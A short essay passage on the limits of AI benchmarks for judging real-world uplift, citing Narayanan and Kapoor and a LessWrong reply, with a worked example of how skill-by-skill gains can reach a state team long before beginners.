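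Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmarks valuable for tracking progress in AI methods, and object only when people take them to measure effects in the world. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply published on LessWrong, grants that those effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. If Amodei is right that intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around other shortages, a score that overstates uplift now could still understate how fast uplift grows later.

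The trend in uplift can also differ between actors while the score rises steadily. Suppose a project takes four skills and a model masters one each year. On a test that gives equal marks for each skill, the model would score 25, 50, 75 and then 100 per cent. Beginners who lack all four skills, and can't finish without every one, would get all their uplift in the fourth year. A state team that lacked only the skill the model mastered first would get all its uplift in the first year, when the score was still 25 per cent. An assessor who waited for a high score would therefore warn about the state team too late, and a warning about beginners at 50 per cent would appear wrong for two years.
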